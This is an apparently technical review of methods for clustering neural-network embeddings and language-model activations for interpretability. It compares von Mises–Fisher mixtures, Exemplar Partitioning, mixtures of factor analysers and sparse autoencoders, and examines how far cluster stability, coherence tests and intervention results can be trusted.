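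The mixture may also have been evaluated on the same images it was fitted to, because the paper uses the MS-COCO validation images for both steps and mentions no held-out subset. With 5,000 images and 500 components, the average component has ten images. Ten unrelated unit vectors each have a cosine of about 0.32 with their own average direction, while a new unrelated vector in 768 dimensions has a cosine close to zero. A mixture this large can therefore give high density to the images used to fit it, even if the images in each component are unrelated. The single Gaussian has far fewer parameters, so it would benefit less from the overlap. Fitting the mixture on MS-COCO's much larger training set would show whether overlap had inflated the mixture's density, and would also provide more images for naming each component.

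### Clusters of language-model activations

In language models, each token (a word or part of a word) has its own activation, so clusters can reflect grammar and context as well as topic. In 2026 a researcher centred activations from layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, scaled them to length one, and clustered them with k-means. The researcher first made 64 clusters from a million activations, then repeatedly split each in two until there were 2,048.

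Many of the first 64 clusters were easy to name, such as verbs, place names or biomedical terms. A cluster of nouns split into objects, spaces, concepts and groups. The word "in" had separate clusters for its use after a verb, in medical text and at the start of a sentence. Other splits made little sense. For example, the verb cluster split into two halves that both contained "is", "was" and "are".

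To test coherence, the researcher showed another language model two sets of 20 text snippets. One set came from a single cluster, and the other had one snippet from each of 20 clusters. The model identified the single-cluster set about 97% of the time, compared with about 79% in the same test on the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE).

The researcher points out that this comparison favours the clusters, because the snippets were always the 20 best examples. Each of the 64 large clusters had about 161,000 candidates, so its best 20 were the top 0.01%. The SAE's 65,536 features had only about 39 candidates each, so the best 20 were about half of them and included many weak examples. Even with 2,048 clusters, the best 20 are about the top 0.4%. A cluster that contains a single word also passes the test easily, since 20 snippets with "in" marked obviously belong together. The test shows that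 the centres of the clusters are coherent, but gives little evidence about typical members.

*Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Rumbelow, 2026) uses a simpler clustering method that needs only one pass through the data. It also starts by centring activations and scaling them to length one. The first activation becomes an exemplar, a fixed reference point. Each later activation joins the region of its nearest exemplar if the cosine distance is below a threshold, and otherwise becomes a new exemplar. The process stops when a whole batch, usually 16,384 activations, produces no new regions. The user sets the threshold as a percentile of the distances between sampled activations, and the threshold determines the number of regions.

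Rumbelow keeps the exemplars fixed because a running average moves as its cluster grows. In her experience, this often produced clusters that absorbed most of the data as they drifted towards the overall average. An exemplar is also a real activation from a known prompt, whereas an average may not resemble any activation the model produces.

Using Gemma-2-2B-it, she tested the regions on AxBench, a benchmark of 500 concepts such as "biographical information about a person". A text's score for a region is the highest cosine similarity between any of the text's tokens and the region's mean direction (or its exemplar). For each concept, she used 144 labelled texts to choose the region that best separated texts with the concept from texts without it, then measured that region's AUROC on 72 new texts.

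| Method | How it uses the labels | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised linear probe | to fit a direction | 0.946 |
| Exemplar Partitioning, mean directions | to choose one of 5,796 regions | 0.937 |
| Word-count classifier | to fit a classifier | 0.931 |
| SAE | to choose one of 16,384 features | 0.911 |
| Exemplar Partitioning, exemplars | to choose one of 5,796 regions | 0.832 |
| SAE, feature paired with the concept | none | 0.755 |

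This is a strong result for a method that built its regions from 3.6 million tokens, about a thousandth of what the SAE's training used. The benchmark's concepts came from descriptions of SAE features, which should, if anything, have helped the SAE.

The table also shows that the benchmark is a weak test of a cluster. A classifier that only counts words scores 0.931, so recognising vocabulary is nearly enough. A coarser version with 226 regions still scored 0.889 on the 500 concepts, so some regions had to serve as the detector for several concepts. Such a region can separate the test texts without being specific to any one of those concepts. The test scores texts by their cosine with the region's mean direction, without checking which region a token belongs to, so it is evidence about that direction rather than about the cluster's boundary.

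A better way to check a name is to use a case where the right answer is known. Rumbelow used 21 versions of Gemma-2-9B-it that other researchers had trained to give clues about a secret word without saying it. She looked for regions that contained activations from the trained version but none from the original, then ranked the model's vocabulary by cosine similarity with each region's mean direction. In 17 models, at least one of these regions had the secret word among its top four, but picking out that region required knowing the word. Without that knowledge, a rule that used only the two regions with the largest excess of activations from the trained version found the word in 13 models.

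### Responsibility is not content

Yu and colleagues read responsibilities as proportions of content, although they are only probabilities of which component produced the embedding. They write an embedding u as

u ≈ Σₖ rₖ μₖ

where rₖ is the responsibility of component k.

In the mixture model, a sum like this predicts the embedding of a second image drawn from the same component as the first. The expected embedding is Σₖ rₖ R̄ₖ μₖ, where R̄ₖ is the mean resultant length of component k. This describes where similar images tend to lie, not what the first image contains. It may also approximate u poorly. A typical member of a component with R̄ = 0.5 lies 60 degrees from the mean direction, so the mean direction accounts for only a quarter of the embedding's squared length.

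Yu and colleagues tested this approximation by passing images repeatedly through CLIP and UnCLIP, a generator that turns a CLIP embedding back into an image, so that errors built up. In one version, they replaced the embedding in each round with a weighted sum of component centres. After six rounds, the images had an average cosine similarity of 0.67 with the originals, compared with 0.59 without the replacement. After the first round, though, images made without the replacement were slightly closer to the originals. The replacement loses some detail at once but stops the images from drifting further.

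A picture of a cat on a laptop shows the difference between a mixture and a sum. Suppose that "cat" and "laptop" are two directions at right angles, and that the image's embedding is an almost even blend, 44 degrees from "cat" and 46 degrees from "laptop". An SAE with these two directions could write the embedding as 0.72 of "cat" plus 0.69 of "laptop". A vMF mixture with one component at each direction, equal weights and κ = 512 gives odds of

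exp(512 × (0.719 − 0.695)) ≈ 300,000 to 1

in favour of "cat". Turning the embedding by two degrees towards "laptop" reverses the odds. The responsibility says almost nothing about the laptop in the first case or the cat in the second, although the content has hardly changed.

A mixture can deal with this by giving the combination its own component, and the CLIP mixture seems to have done so. For one image, Yu and colleagues report 84.4% for a component named "cat, laptop, computer" and 14.2% for "laptop, computer, table". The 84.4% is best read as a sign that the embedding resembles those of other pictures with a cat and a computer. It can't be the proportion of cat, since the same component also stands for the laptop, and "laptop" appears in both names.

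### One component or a sum of features

The number of components grows quickly if each combination gets its own. A hundred kinds of object can form 4,950 pairs, so a mixture would need thousands of components or would have to merge many of the pairs. An SAE could in principle describe all of the pairs with 100 directions.

A reader of *An Introduction to Exemplar Partitioning* objected that clustering activations, by any method, may produce no region that contains all of a concept and nothing else. One region might capture happiness together with yellow and sunshine, for example, and another might capture happiness together with tasty food.

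Rumbelow's own experiment with colours shows the problem. She ran Gemma-2-2B on 300 short prompts such as "40 (blue) red", each with a number, a colour in brackets and a different final colour, and clustered the activations of the last token. A high threshold gave three regions, one for each final colour, and a lower threshold gave six, one for each ordered pair of colours. In a second version, yellow appeared only in brackets. It had no region of its own at any reported threshold, but it did split the regions for red and blue.

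Rumbelow explains this by treating an activation as a weighted sum of features. Activations are close together when they share their heaviest features, so coarse clusters follow the heaviest feature and finer ones divide it by progressively lighter ones. A feature that is always lighter than its neighbours never gets its own cluster. The information isn't necessarily lost, because in the colour experiment the second-nearest exemplar always matched the colour in brackets. But Rumbelow points out that an activation near two exemplars is not necessarily their sum.

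An SAE makes an assumption too, that an activation is a sum of directions, and it can also learn a single direction for a common combination such as a cat on a laptop. How well each method reconstructs activations doesn't show which assumption is right. In a weekend experiment described in *StefanHex's Shortform*, k-means accounted for 72% to 87% of the variance in a model's activations, about as much as a basic SAE and less than better SAEs. StefanHex didn't consider this evidence for or against SAEs.

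Clusters and SAE features seem to pick out different things. Rumbelow compared the tokens that scored highest on each cluster's mean direction with those that scored highest on each SAE feature. Depending on the threshold, only 11% to 20% of the clusters had a close match among the SAE features. This comparison doesn't show which method is right.

Whether a mixture or a sum is better probably depends on the question. A mixture suits alternatives that exclude one another, such as which word a token is or which crop covers a field, while a sum suits properties that occur together, such as the objects in a photograph. A mixture can still be used just to sort photographs into manageable groups, provided that nobody reads a group as a list of the objects in each photograph.

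### Directions that describe and directions that a model uses

A component's mean direction summarises everything its members have in common, including features unrelated to its name. Suppose most cat pictures were taken indoors, so that the mean direction of the "cat" component is 0.8 "cat" plus 0.6 "indoors", where the two directions are perpendicular. An empty room whose embedding points exactly along "indoors" then has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the "cat" component. Removing the mean direction from the room's embedding changes it from (0, 1) to (−0.48, 0.64), which reduces its "indoors" coordinate and makes its "cat" coordinate negative.

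The direction can still be an excellent description of the group, and a good detector of cats in a collection with few empty rooms, but this doesn't show that the model uses it. A model uses a direction if later computation depends on it. Testing this requires an intervention in which we change an embedding along the direction and check whether the output changes in the way the name predicts.

Yu and colleagues intervened on a component associated with cats. They took a whitened embedding, removed or amplified the part along the component's mean direction, restored the original length and decoded the result with UnCLIP. Removing the direction suppressed the cat in the generated image, and amplifying it made the cat more prominent. The direction therefore contains information about cats that a generator can use, which visual similarity among the cluster's members would not establish by itself.

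However, UnCLIP is a separate model, so the experiment doesn't show how CLIP uses the direction. CLIP itself compares images with captions, so a direct test would remove the direction and check whether the image's match with "a cat" falls while its match with "a laptop" stays the same. The paper also shows the effect only through example images and reports no comparison with a random direction or with the plain average of cat pictures.

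The Qwen experiment replaced a whole activation instead of adjusting it along one direction. The new activation pointed along a cluster's centre and kept the original activation's distance from the overall average. After the words "import java", the unaltered model continued with the name of a Java package. Replacing the last activation with the centre of an "org" cluster made the model continue with packages whose names begin with "org". In another example, using the centre of a full-stop cluster made the model start a new sentence in the middle of one.

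These results show that a cluster centre can replace a real activation well enough for the model to keep working, but not that the cluster is a unit in the model's computation. Replacing one token's activation with the typical activation of another should make the model continue as if the other token had been in the input, and an average of any suitable set of "org" activations might have the same effect.

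A stricter test is whether an edit can change one property while leaving others fixed. The RAVEL benchmark tests this with facts about an entity, such as a city's country and language. When Rumbelow edited activations through a set of 203 regions, the score for changing the intended property was only about 0.06 out of 1, while the score for leaving other properties alone was about 0.5. The same regions can be good for detecting topics but poor for editing, because a region's mean direction combines many properties. This set was coarse, and a finer one might do better.

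### Keeping length and local shape

Another approach keeps the idea of clusters but drops the sphere. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, model raw activations, with their original lengths, as a mixture of factor analysers. Each component k is an elongated Gaussian that generates an activation as

x = μₖ + Wₖ z + ε

Here μₖ is the component's centre, which is a position and not just a direction. The ten columns of Wₖ are the main directions in which the cluster varies, z contains the coordinates along them, and ε is noise.

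The ten columns make a component's shape more flexible than a vMF component's but less flexible than a fully elongated cluster's. In 768 dimensions, the component has about 8,400 parameters of its own, compared with 768 for a vMF component and 295,295 for a fully elongated cluster.

Shafran and colleagues fitted mixtures of 1,000 to 32,000 components to 100 million activations from two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Some components were narrow, such as one for the word "National" in different contexts, and others were broad, such as one for genres of film and fiction. In the genre component, different columns of Wₖ separated fantasy, television comedy and detective stories. A vMF component can describe this kind of variation only as even scatter around its mean direction.

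A concept was often spread over several components. Of 670 components, 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours, and 20% with all three. "Emotions", for example, consisted of separate regions for happiness, surprise and other emotions. This is a problem for methods that look for one component per concept. *MAxBench* (2026) scores each component by its average responsibility for activations with a concept, minus its average for activations without it, then picks the component with the highest score. If a concept is spread evenly over ten components, none of them can score more than about 0.1, even if together they capture it perfectly.

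To compare the interpretability of factor analysers and SAEs, Shafran and colleagues split each activation into the parts that each method uses to rebuild it. They then measured what fraction of the parts' total length came from parts that made sense in context. The fraction was 0.96 for the factor analysers and 0.29 for SAEs, but the tests differed. The factor analysers use only two parts, the centre and the local offset, and people judged the offset by whether the activation's neighbours shared a theme. An SAE uses many parts, and a language model judged whether an existing description of each one fitted the text, so some SAE features may have failed because their descriptions were poor.

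Modelling the local shape clearly helps with reconstruction. Ordinary k-means with the same number of clusters had an error 1.3 to 1.5 times as large. In the paper's own figures, the factor analysers with 32,000 components had a lower error than the SAE at two of the four layers tested, although the paper states that SAEs reconstructed activations better in every setting.

The strongest evidence comes from interventions, in which a researcher moves part of an activation from one input to another and checks whether the model's answer changes as predicted. The table gives the percentage of correct outcomes. The first three rows come from RAVEL, and the last concerns the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. DAS is a supervised method that learns which directions in the activation to move.

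| Property | SAE, Gemma | Factor analysers, Gemma | DAS, Gemma | SAE, Llama | Factor analysers, Llama | DAS, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 71.7 | 85.7 | 84.2 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 81.1 |
| Language | 58.9 | 64.0 | 69.7 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 69.1 |
| Country | 56.1 | 60.0 | 67.7 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 64.1 |
| Answer position | 64.9 | 80.2 | 92.0 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 91.7 |

The factor analysers beat the SAEs in all eight comparisons, but they had an advantage. Shafran and colleagues trained new factor analysers for these tests on the benchmark's training data, whereas the SAEs were general-purpose.

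On Gemma, using only the components' centres left the three RAVEL scores almost unchanged (86, 64 and 59) but cut the answer-position score from 80 to 39. Some properties therefore depend on which region an activation is in, and others on where it lies within that region. A clustering method that reports only the component would miss the second kind. A single factor analyser with no clusters matched the mixture on RAVEL but scored only 35 on answer position, so the mixture helped on the harder task.

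The centres also behave more like positions than directions. Shafran and colleagues tried two ways of steering Gemma's text towards a component's theme and scored the results for relevance and fluency. Moving the activation part of the way towards the centre scored 0.24 on average, while adding the centre to the activation as a direction scored 0.12. For SAE features, moving towards the feature scored 0.177 and adding it as a direction scored 0.195, a difference that could be chance in a sample of 100 features.

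A vMF component's mean direction has no length, so it doesn't specify a position in the original space. An analyst who wants to steer with it has to supply a length, such as the average length of the component's members before they were scaled to unit length, and undo any centring or whitening. Steering with clusters is also easy to overrate. In the full test, factor analysers usually beat SAEs, but the steered text was somewhat less fluent, and telling the model in the prompt what to write about worked better than either method.

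Shafran and colleagues did not compare their method with a vMF mixture, and Yu and colleagues did not test factor analysers, so it is still unknown how much a vMF mixture loses by ignoring length and local shape. Fitting a vMF mixture and factor analysers to the same model's activations, with equal numbers of components, and testing them with the same interventions would measure this loss directly.

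## How stable the clusters are

Identifiability theorems describe the best possible solution to a training problem, but an analyst works with one fit to one set of data. The analyst can check whether the clusters are stable by changing something that should not matter, repeating the work and seeing whether the same clusters come back. The table lists five such changes.

| Change | How to compare the results | Could a unit-norm constraint on the encoder help? |
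|---|---|---|
| Clustering seed | adjusted Rand index, or matched cosine of centres | only if training also separates the clusters better |
| Data sample | the same measures, with the Rand index computed on a third sample | only if training also separates the clusters better |
| Retrained encoder | adjusted Rand index, or matched cosine after rotating one run onto the other | yes, by limiting how far the angles can differ |
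| Preprocessing | adjusted Rand index | partly, since the analyst no longer chooses whether to scale |
| Number of clusters | how far the small clusters nest inside the large ones | no |

Testing the clustering seed first makes sense because the result provides a baseline for the other tests. If two fits that differ only in their seed have an agreement of 0.6, then an agreement of 0.6 between fits with and without whitening is not evidence that whitening matters.

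### Two measures of agreement

The adjusted Rand index (ARI) counts pairs of inputs. Let B be the number of pairs that share a cluster in both fits, M the average number that share a cluster in a single fit, and E the value of B that chance would produce with clusters of the same sizes. Then

ARI = (B − E) / (M − E).

Suppose one fit groups six inputs as ABC and DEF, while another groups them as AB and CDEF. Six pairs share a cluster in the first fit, seven in the second and four in both. There are 15 pairs in total, so the overlap expected by chance is E = 6 × 7 / 15 = 2.8. The mean of the two pair counts is M = 6.5, so the ARI is (4 − 2.8) / (6.5 − 2.8) = 0.32. The ARI depends only on the cluster labels, so it can be used to compare fits from different embedding spaces.

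The matched cosine compares the cluster centres instead. The Hungarian algorithm pairs each centre in one fit with a different centre in the other so that their total cosine similarity is as large as possible, and the score is the average similarity over the pairs. Both fits must use the same coordinates.

Centres can match well even when the data contain no clusters. Suppose points lie evenly around a circle, and a fit cuts the circle into 12 arcs of 30 degrees. If a second fit shifts every cut by 15 degrees, the matched centres have a cosine of 0.97, but each old cluster is split evenly between two new ones, and the adjusted Rand index (ARI) is only 0.45. The ARI can also be high when there are no clusters, because k-means with two clusters reliably cuts a long, evenly filled cloud across its middle. Stability is therefore necessary for a meaningful cluster, but not sufficient.

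### Five stream orders

Exemplar Partitioning depends on the order of the data, because the first activation that lands in an empty area becomes a region's fixed reference point. Rumbelow measured this dependence by building regions from five shuffled streams of Gemma-2-2B activations, at each of three distance thresholds. She matched the regions by their mean directions and averaged each region's cosine similarity with its matches in the other four builds.

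She also looked for a way to predict this stability from a single build. Her statistic is

D = log₁₀(nR̄²)

where n is the number of members in a region and R̄ is their mean resultant length. The table divides the regions into fifths by D and gives the average matched cosine in each fifth. The last column is the rank correlation between D and the matched cosine.

| Average number of regions | Lowest fifth | Second | Middle | Fourth | Highest fifth | Correlation |
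|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,934 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| 1,237 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| 303 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.67 |

The statistic D takes little compute and is clearly useful for ranking regions, but most of its predictive power comes from n, the number of members in a region. The logarithm of n alone correlates with stability at 0.62 to 0.65, while R̄ alone correlates at 0.30 to 0.43. An analyst who discards regions with a low D will therefore mostly discard small ones, some of which may represent rare but real concepts.

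Simple geometry explains why nR̄² matters. The average of n members has a part of length R̄ along the true centre and a random part with a typical length of √((1 − R̄²)/n). If two independent samples come from the same cluster, the cosine between their mean directions is therefore about

nR̄² / (nR̄² + 1 − R̄²).

With R̄ = 0.5, the expected cosine between the mean directions of two independent samples is 0.77 for samples of ten and 0.97 for samples of 100. Sampling noise alone would produce a cosine of 0.81, typical of the highest fifth, if regions had only about 13 members. But Rumbelow's stopping rule requires a whole batch of activations, usually 16,384, to produce no new regions, which implies more than 50 members per region on average at the coarsest threshold. Sampling noise therefore can't explain most of the disagreement among the best regions. Rumbelow attributes the rest to boundaries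 that move with the reference points, as in the shifted-arcs example.

The builds may also have used partly different activations, since each one ends when new regions stop appearing. If so, the test varies both the seed and the sample.

### The link to the Rayleigh test

Apart from a factor of d, nR̄² is the statistic that Rayleigh proposed in 1919 for testing whether directions are uniform:

Rayleigh statistic = d n R̄²

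For a large uniform sample, it follows a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom, as *Frame theory in directional statistics* (2011) explains. That distribution has a mean of d, so nR̄² averages one under uniformity, and D is then about zero. The exact relation is

nR̄² = 1 + (n − 1) c̄

where c̄ is the average cosine between two different members. D is therefore positive whenever the members point in similar directions on average.

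The chi-squared approximation requires a sample that is large relative to the dimension. *On high-dimensional sign tests* (2013) adapts the test to high dimensions by subtracting the statistic's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, √(2d). In Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, nR̄² has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 0.03 under uniformity, so a value of 1.1 would be strong evidence against uniformity. According to *Testing uniformity on high-dimensional spheres against monotone rotationally symmetric alternatives* (2015), the test also has good power against distributions with a single round peak, such as the vMF.

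The Rayleigh test can't show that a cluster is real, because the clustering algorithm grouped its members because they were close together. If an algorithm cuts a uniform circle in half, 100 points in one half have an R̄ of 0.64 and an nR̄² of about 41. The test would overwhelmingly reject uniformity, although the circle has no clusters. D is best used for ranking regions, as Rumbelow uses it.

### Sparse autoencoders under a new seed

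Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have a similar problem. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched it to the same feature in the other SAE, with cosines of at least 0.7. On Pythia-160M, a small language model, two SAEs with 32,768 features shared only 42% of them. On Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with about 131,000 features shared 30%. Even across nine runs, about 35% of a run's features appeared in no other run.

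Some of these unshared features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description was a good predictor of where it would be active. So a feature may not reappear even if it is easy to interpret.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and counted a feature as recurring in another run if any decoder direction in that run had a cosine of at least 0.7 with it. By this looser criterion, the average feature recurred in about 75% of the other runs. Most features recurred in almost every run, while a smaller group almost never recurred. Removing the stable features damaged the SAE's reconstructions and the language model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

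Papers use different criteria, so their figures are hard to compare. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports three measures side by side, ranging from the average highest cosine to Paulo and Belrose's strict definition. The usual threshold, a cosine of 0.7, is also loose. It corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, so two features that both match a third can be at right angles to each other. Regions in Rumbelow's test had an average matched cosine between 0.70 and 0.73, close to this threshold.

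Training settings also strongly affect stability. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) found that 64% of features recurred in all three of their runs when each activation used 64 features, but only 3% did when it used 256. Like Rumbelow, they tried to predict stability from a single run. Six simple statistics together reached an AUROC of 0.869. The best single statistic, a feature's average cosine similarity with its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary, reached 0.816.

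Features in crowded areas recurred more often than isolated ones, the opposite of what Lim and colleagues had expected. A feature in a crowded area might simply have more chances to match by accident, so they compared when the matched features were active. The median correlation was 0.90, so the matches were mostly genuine.

The standard SAE training recipe keeps every decoder direction at length one. Unit length alone therefore doesn't make learned directions reproducible. (In case (b) the constraint applies to the encoder's output instead, so this is only indirect evidence about such encoders.)

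Gerasimov and colleagues found that their unstable features differed between runs but together occupied much the same subspace. The instability likely arises because each run represents that subspace with different axes. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) likewise predicts that the starting weights matter less for agreement on subspaces than for agreement on single directions. Mixtures probably have a similar weakness, because where embeddings fill an area evenly, a mixture still has to divide it, and the boundaries may change with the seed.

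A conclusion can be stable even if the features or clusters it is based on are not. *PhysSAE* (2026) studies networks that solve physics equations, and its SAE features had an average matched cosine of only about 0.35 across seeds. But its measure of how concentrated the causally important features are stayed stable when the underlying networks were retrained. An analyst can therefore test whether the final claim is stable, as well as whether the clusters are.

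A seed test must also vary the initialisation. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports that archetypal SAEs appeared more stable because every run had the same initialisation. Likewise, if every fit of a vMF mixture starts from the same spherical k-means result, the fits may agree only for that reason.

### Small clusters and new samples

Small clusters look tighter than they are, because a few unrelated directions don't fully cancel out when averaged. Ten unrelated unit vectors in 512 dimensions have an R̄ of about 0.32 and a fitted κ of about 180, although the true concentration is zero. The table compares these values with those of a real cluster that has a true R̄ of 0.5 and a true κ of 341.

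| Members | Typical fitted κ, unrelated vectors | Typical fitted κ, real cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 180 | 432 |
| 100 | 52 | 350 |
| 1,000 | 16 | 342 |

The average cosine between different members, c̄ = (nR̄² − 1)/(n − 1), corrects this error. It is about zero for ten unrelated vectors and about 0.25 for ten members of the real cluster, which matches the true R̄ of 0.5 after taking the square root. The correction doesn't remove the further bias from choosing members that lie close together. To address that bias, an analyst can assign new inputs to the clusters and measure their average cosine with the old centres.

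The CLIP mixture of Yu and colleagues has 500 components, with only ten images each on average. The version of CLIP in their interpretation experiment has 512-dimensional embeddings, so a component of average size would have a κ of about 180 even if its images had nothing in common. A high κ in this mixture is therefore weak evidence that a component represents a concept.

The components may also change with a new sample. By the earlier formula, if a cluster has a true R̄ of 0.5, the mean directions of two ten-image samples from it would have a cosine of only 0.77. With a true R̄ of 0.3, the cosine would be 0.50. It should be lower still in real fits, because the formula assumes the analyst already knows which images belong to the cluster.

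Yu and colleagues don't report refitting the mixture with a different seed or sample. A suitable test would be to fit one mixture to each of two separate sets of images, label a third set with both, and compute the adjusted Rand index (ARI) between the two labelings. MS-COCO's training set is large enough for this.

### Forcing clusters to have equal sizes

A clustering can also fail by putting most of the data into a few clusters. In *GEM*, Min, Qiao and colleagues (2026) call this cluster collapse and modify the vMF mixture to prevent it. They sort web pages into categories so that developers can choose how much of each to use when training a language model.

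GEM scales the document embeddings to length one and fits a mixture, with 24 components in the main experiments. One of its two changes to the usual method is to fix every component's weight at 1/K, so a component gains no advantage from being large. This change probably has little effect by itself, because GEM's concentrations are around 900. At that concentration, making a weight ten times as large has the same effect as raising the cosine similarity by only 0.003.

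The other change is a balance penalty. If πₖ is the share of documents in component k, GEM subtracts

(λ/2) Σₖ (πₖ − 1/K)²

from the objective. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty and is 5,000 in the main experiments. The expectation step then has to trade a good fit against equal sizes, and GEM solves this step approximately with a method that never lowers the objective.

The strength of the penalty is unclear from the formula. The objective adds up the fit over all N documents but includes the penalty only once, so the penalty's effect on one document's log-odds is λ(πₖ − 1/K)/N. For a component with 10% of a million documents, this is 0.0003. Min and colleagues say they chose λ to match the scale of the log-odds, which suggests that their program doesn't divide by N. If so, the same component would lose 292 from its log-odds, equivalent to a drop of 0.32 in cosine similarity,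 and the penalty could move documents into clusters that fit them much less well.

Min and colleagues tested the categories by training language models with 1.1 billion parameters on 25 billion tokens each. They used three published methods (DoReMi, Perf and RegMix) to decide how much text to take from each category. The table shows average accuracy on nine tests of knowledge and reasoning. The last column comes from a separate ablation, and the paper doesn't name the mixing method for it.

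| Categories | DoReMi | Perf | RegMix | Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | 39.94 | 41.04 | 40.72 | 38.5 |
| Spherical k-means | 42.77 | 42.78 | 40.63 | 40.6 |
| vMF mixture without the penalty | – | 43.68 | – | 41.3 |
| GEM | 43.95 | 44.79 | 41.45 | 42.1 |

In the ablation, each step seems to help, from switching to angles, to using a mixture, to balancing cluster sizes, although the benefit of angles depends on the mixing method applied afterwards. Under RegMix, spherical k-means did slightly worse than ordinary k-means. GEM has the highest average under all three mixing methods.

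The gain from the mixture is also hard to explain. Min and colleagues credit soft assignment, but with κ around 900, a point whose cosine similarity to one centre is just 0.01 higher than to another already has odds of about 8,000 to 1 of belonging to the closer one. The weights are equal and the fitted concentrations vary by only about 4%, so the mixture should behave almost exactly like spherical k-means from the same starting centres.

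Chance may account for some of the smaller differences. All the scores on COPA, one of the nine tests, are whole percentages, which suggests that Min and colleagues used the common validation set of 100 questions. The standard error of such a score is about five percentage points, which alone contributes about 0.8 points to the uncertainty in the overall average. That is as large as either of the last two steps in the ablation. The penalty's effect under Perf is also uneven, with an average of 43.68 with no penalty, 43.70 with λ = 1,000, 44.79 with 5,000 and 44.05 with 10,000. Repeating the training runs would show how much of this pattern is noise.

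Balancing the clusters makes them harder to interpret, whether or not it improves accuracy. In an ordinary mixture, a component with 20% of the documents suggests a common subject. GEM pushes every component towards about 4%, so it tends to split common subjects and merge rare ones, and a cluster's size no longer shows how frequent its subject is. Balanced clusters may suit a developer who wants categories of manageable size, but someone interpreting the encoder could mistake the forced divisions for distinctions that the encoder makes.

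The same concern applies to GEM's stress test. When Min and colleagues added machine-written educational text to the web pages, k-means put 37.5% of it into two clusters, while GEM kept cluster sizes balanced. They treat the k-means result as a failure, but large clusters may have described the added text correctly if it was unusually uniform.

Preventing collapse could make clusters more stable, but it could also make the boundaries that divide large subjects more arbitrary. Min and colleagues don't report fitting GEM with several clustering seeds, so we don't know which effect is stronger.

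### A stable score is not a stable clustering

Yu and colleagues varied the number of components from 70 to 1,000. The table shows their Semantic Relevance score, which compares keywords with human captions, for three and for ten keywords per component. The last column gives the κ that unrelated vectors would produce in a component of average size.

| Components | Score, 3 keywords | Score, 10 keywords | Images per component | κ from chance alone |
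|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 0.643 | 0.670 | 71 | 61 |
| 100 | 0.644 | 0.670 | 50 | 74 |
| 300 | 0.645 | 0.672 | 17 | 133 |
| 500 | 0.644 | 0.673 | 10 | 180 |
| 800 | 0.642 | 0.671 | 6 | 244 |
| 1,000 | 0.643 | 0.671 | 5 | 286 |

The clusters must change considerably when the average component shrinks from 71 images to five, although Yu and colleagues conclude that the mixture's structure is robust. The score still changes by only about 0.003 in each column, which is possible because many different groupings of everyday photographs produce keywords such as "people", "street" and "table".

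Fitting GEM's clusters on 10 billion tokens instead of 1 billion raised average accuracy only from 44.37 to 44.86, but this also doesn't show whether the documents stayed in the same clusters. In a separate test of 12 to 48 clusters, accuracy peaked at 41.21 with 36 clusters. That is well below the 44.79 in the main results, which used 24 clusters and the same mixing method, so the two experiments can't be compared directly.

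The ARI also isn't ideal for comparing fits with different numbers of clusters. If a second fit splits each of 70 equal clusters into seven equal parts, the ARI is only about 0.25, even though every small cluster lies entirely inside a large one. A better measure is the share of each small cluster that lies inside a single large one, compared with the share after randomly shuffling the labels. If most small clusters nest well, the analyst can describe them as subdivisions of the large ones. Otherwise, the interpretation of the model has changed with the number of clusters.

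A similar comparison can test the effect of preprocessing. For example, an analyst could fit the mixture with several seeds on whitened embeddings and several on unwhitened ones, then compare the average ARI within each group with the average between the groups. If the average between the groups is much lower, whitening changes the clusters more than the seed does.

### Retrained encoders

In case (a), clusters that disappear after retraining can still describe the original model accurately. Retraining matters when an analyst makes a claim about a training method or about the data. It matters more in case (b), where the analyst trained the encoder and could easily have obtained a different one.

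The best measurements of how much a unit-norm encoder varies across runs come from neuroscience. *Learnable latent embeddings for joint behavioural and neural analysis* (Schneider, Lee and Mathis, 2023) introduced CEBRA, a contrastive encoder for recordings of brain activity. CEBRA normally scales its output to length one. It learns from pairs of moments that are close in time or share a feature of behaviour, such as the animal's position.

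Schneider and colleagues used recordings from rats running along a track to compare CEBRA with other methods. They trained each method ten times with the same settings, then used linear regression to predict each run's embeddings from every other run's, which gave 90 comparisons. They used the R² of these regressions to measure consistency. CEBRA's runs were more consistent than those of the other methods, and their consistency varied less.

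This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the unit-norm constraint was responsible. The other methods differ from CEBRA in their training objectives and in how they use time and behaviour. When CEBRA uses position to choose its pairs, the position labels also push every run towards a similar arrangement. Training the same encoder with and without the constraint would test its effect directly.

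High consistency also doesn't guarantee the same clusters. According to the theory behind CEBRA, runs should agree up to a linear map. If the embeddings cover the sphere, unit length makes this map a rotation, which would preserve the clusters. But Schneider and colleagues found that the rat embeddings formed a ring, as expected for an animal running back and forth along a track. A ring doesn't cover the sphere, so this argument doesn't show that the map is a rotation.

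When unit-length embeddings lie on a ring, a linear map can change the angles between them and still leave every point at length one. Suppose one run puts the ring 60 degrees from an axis of an ordinary sphere, and another puts it 30 degrees away. Shrinking the two directions across the axis and stretching the one along it turns the first ring exactly into the second, so a linear regression would give an R² of 1. But points on opposite sides of the ring are 120 degrees apart in the first run and 60 in the second, so their cosine changes from −0.5 to 0.5. If the data also contain inputs away from the ring, clustering by angle could group the data differently in the two runs.

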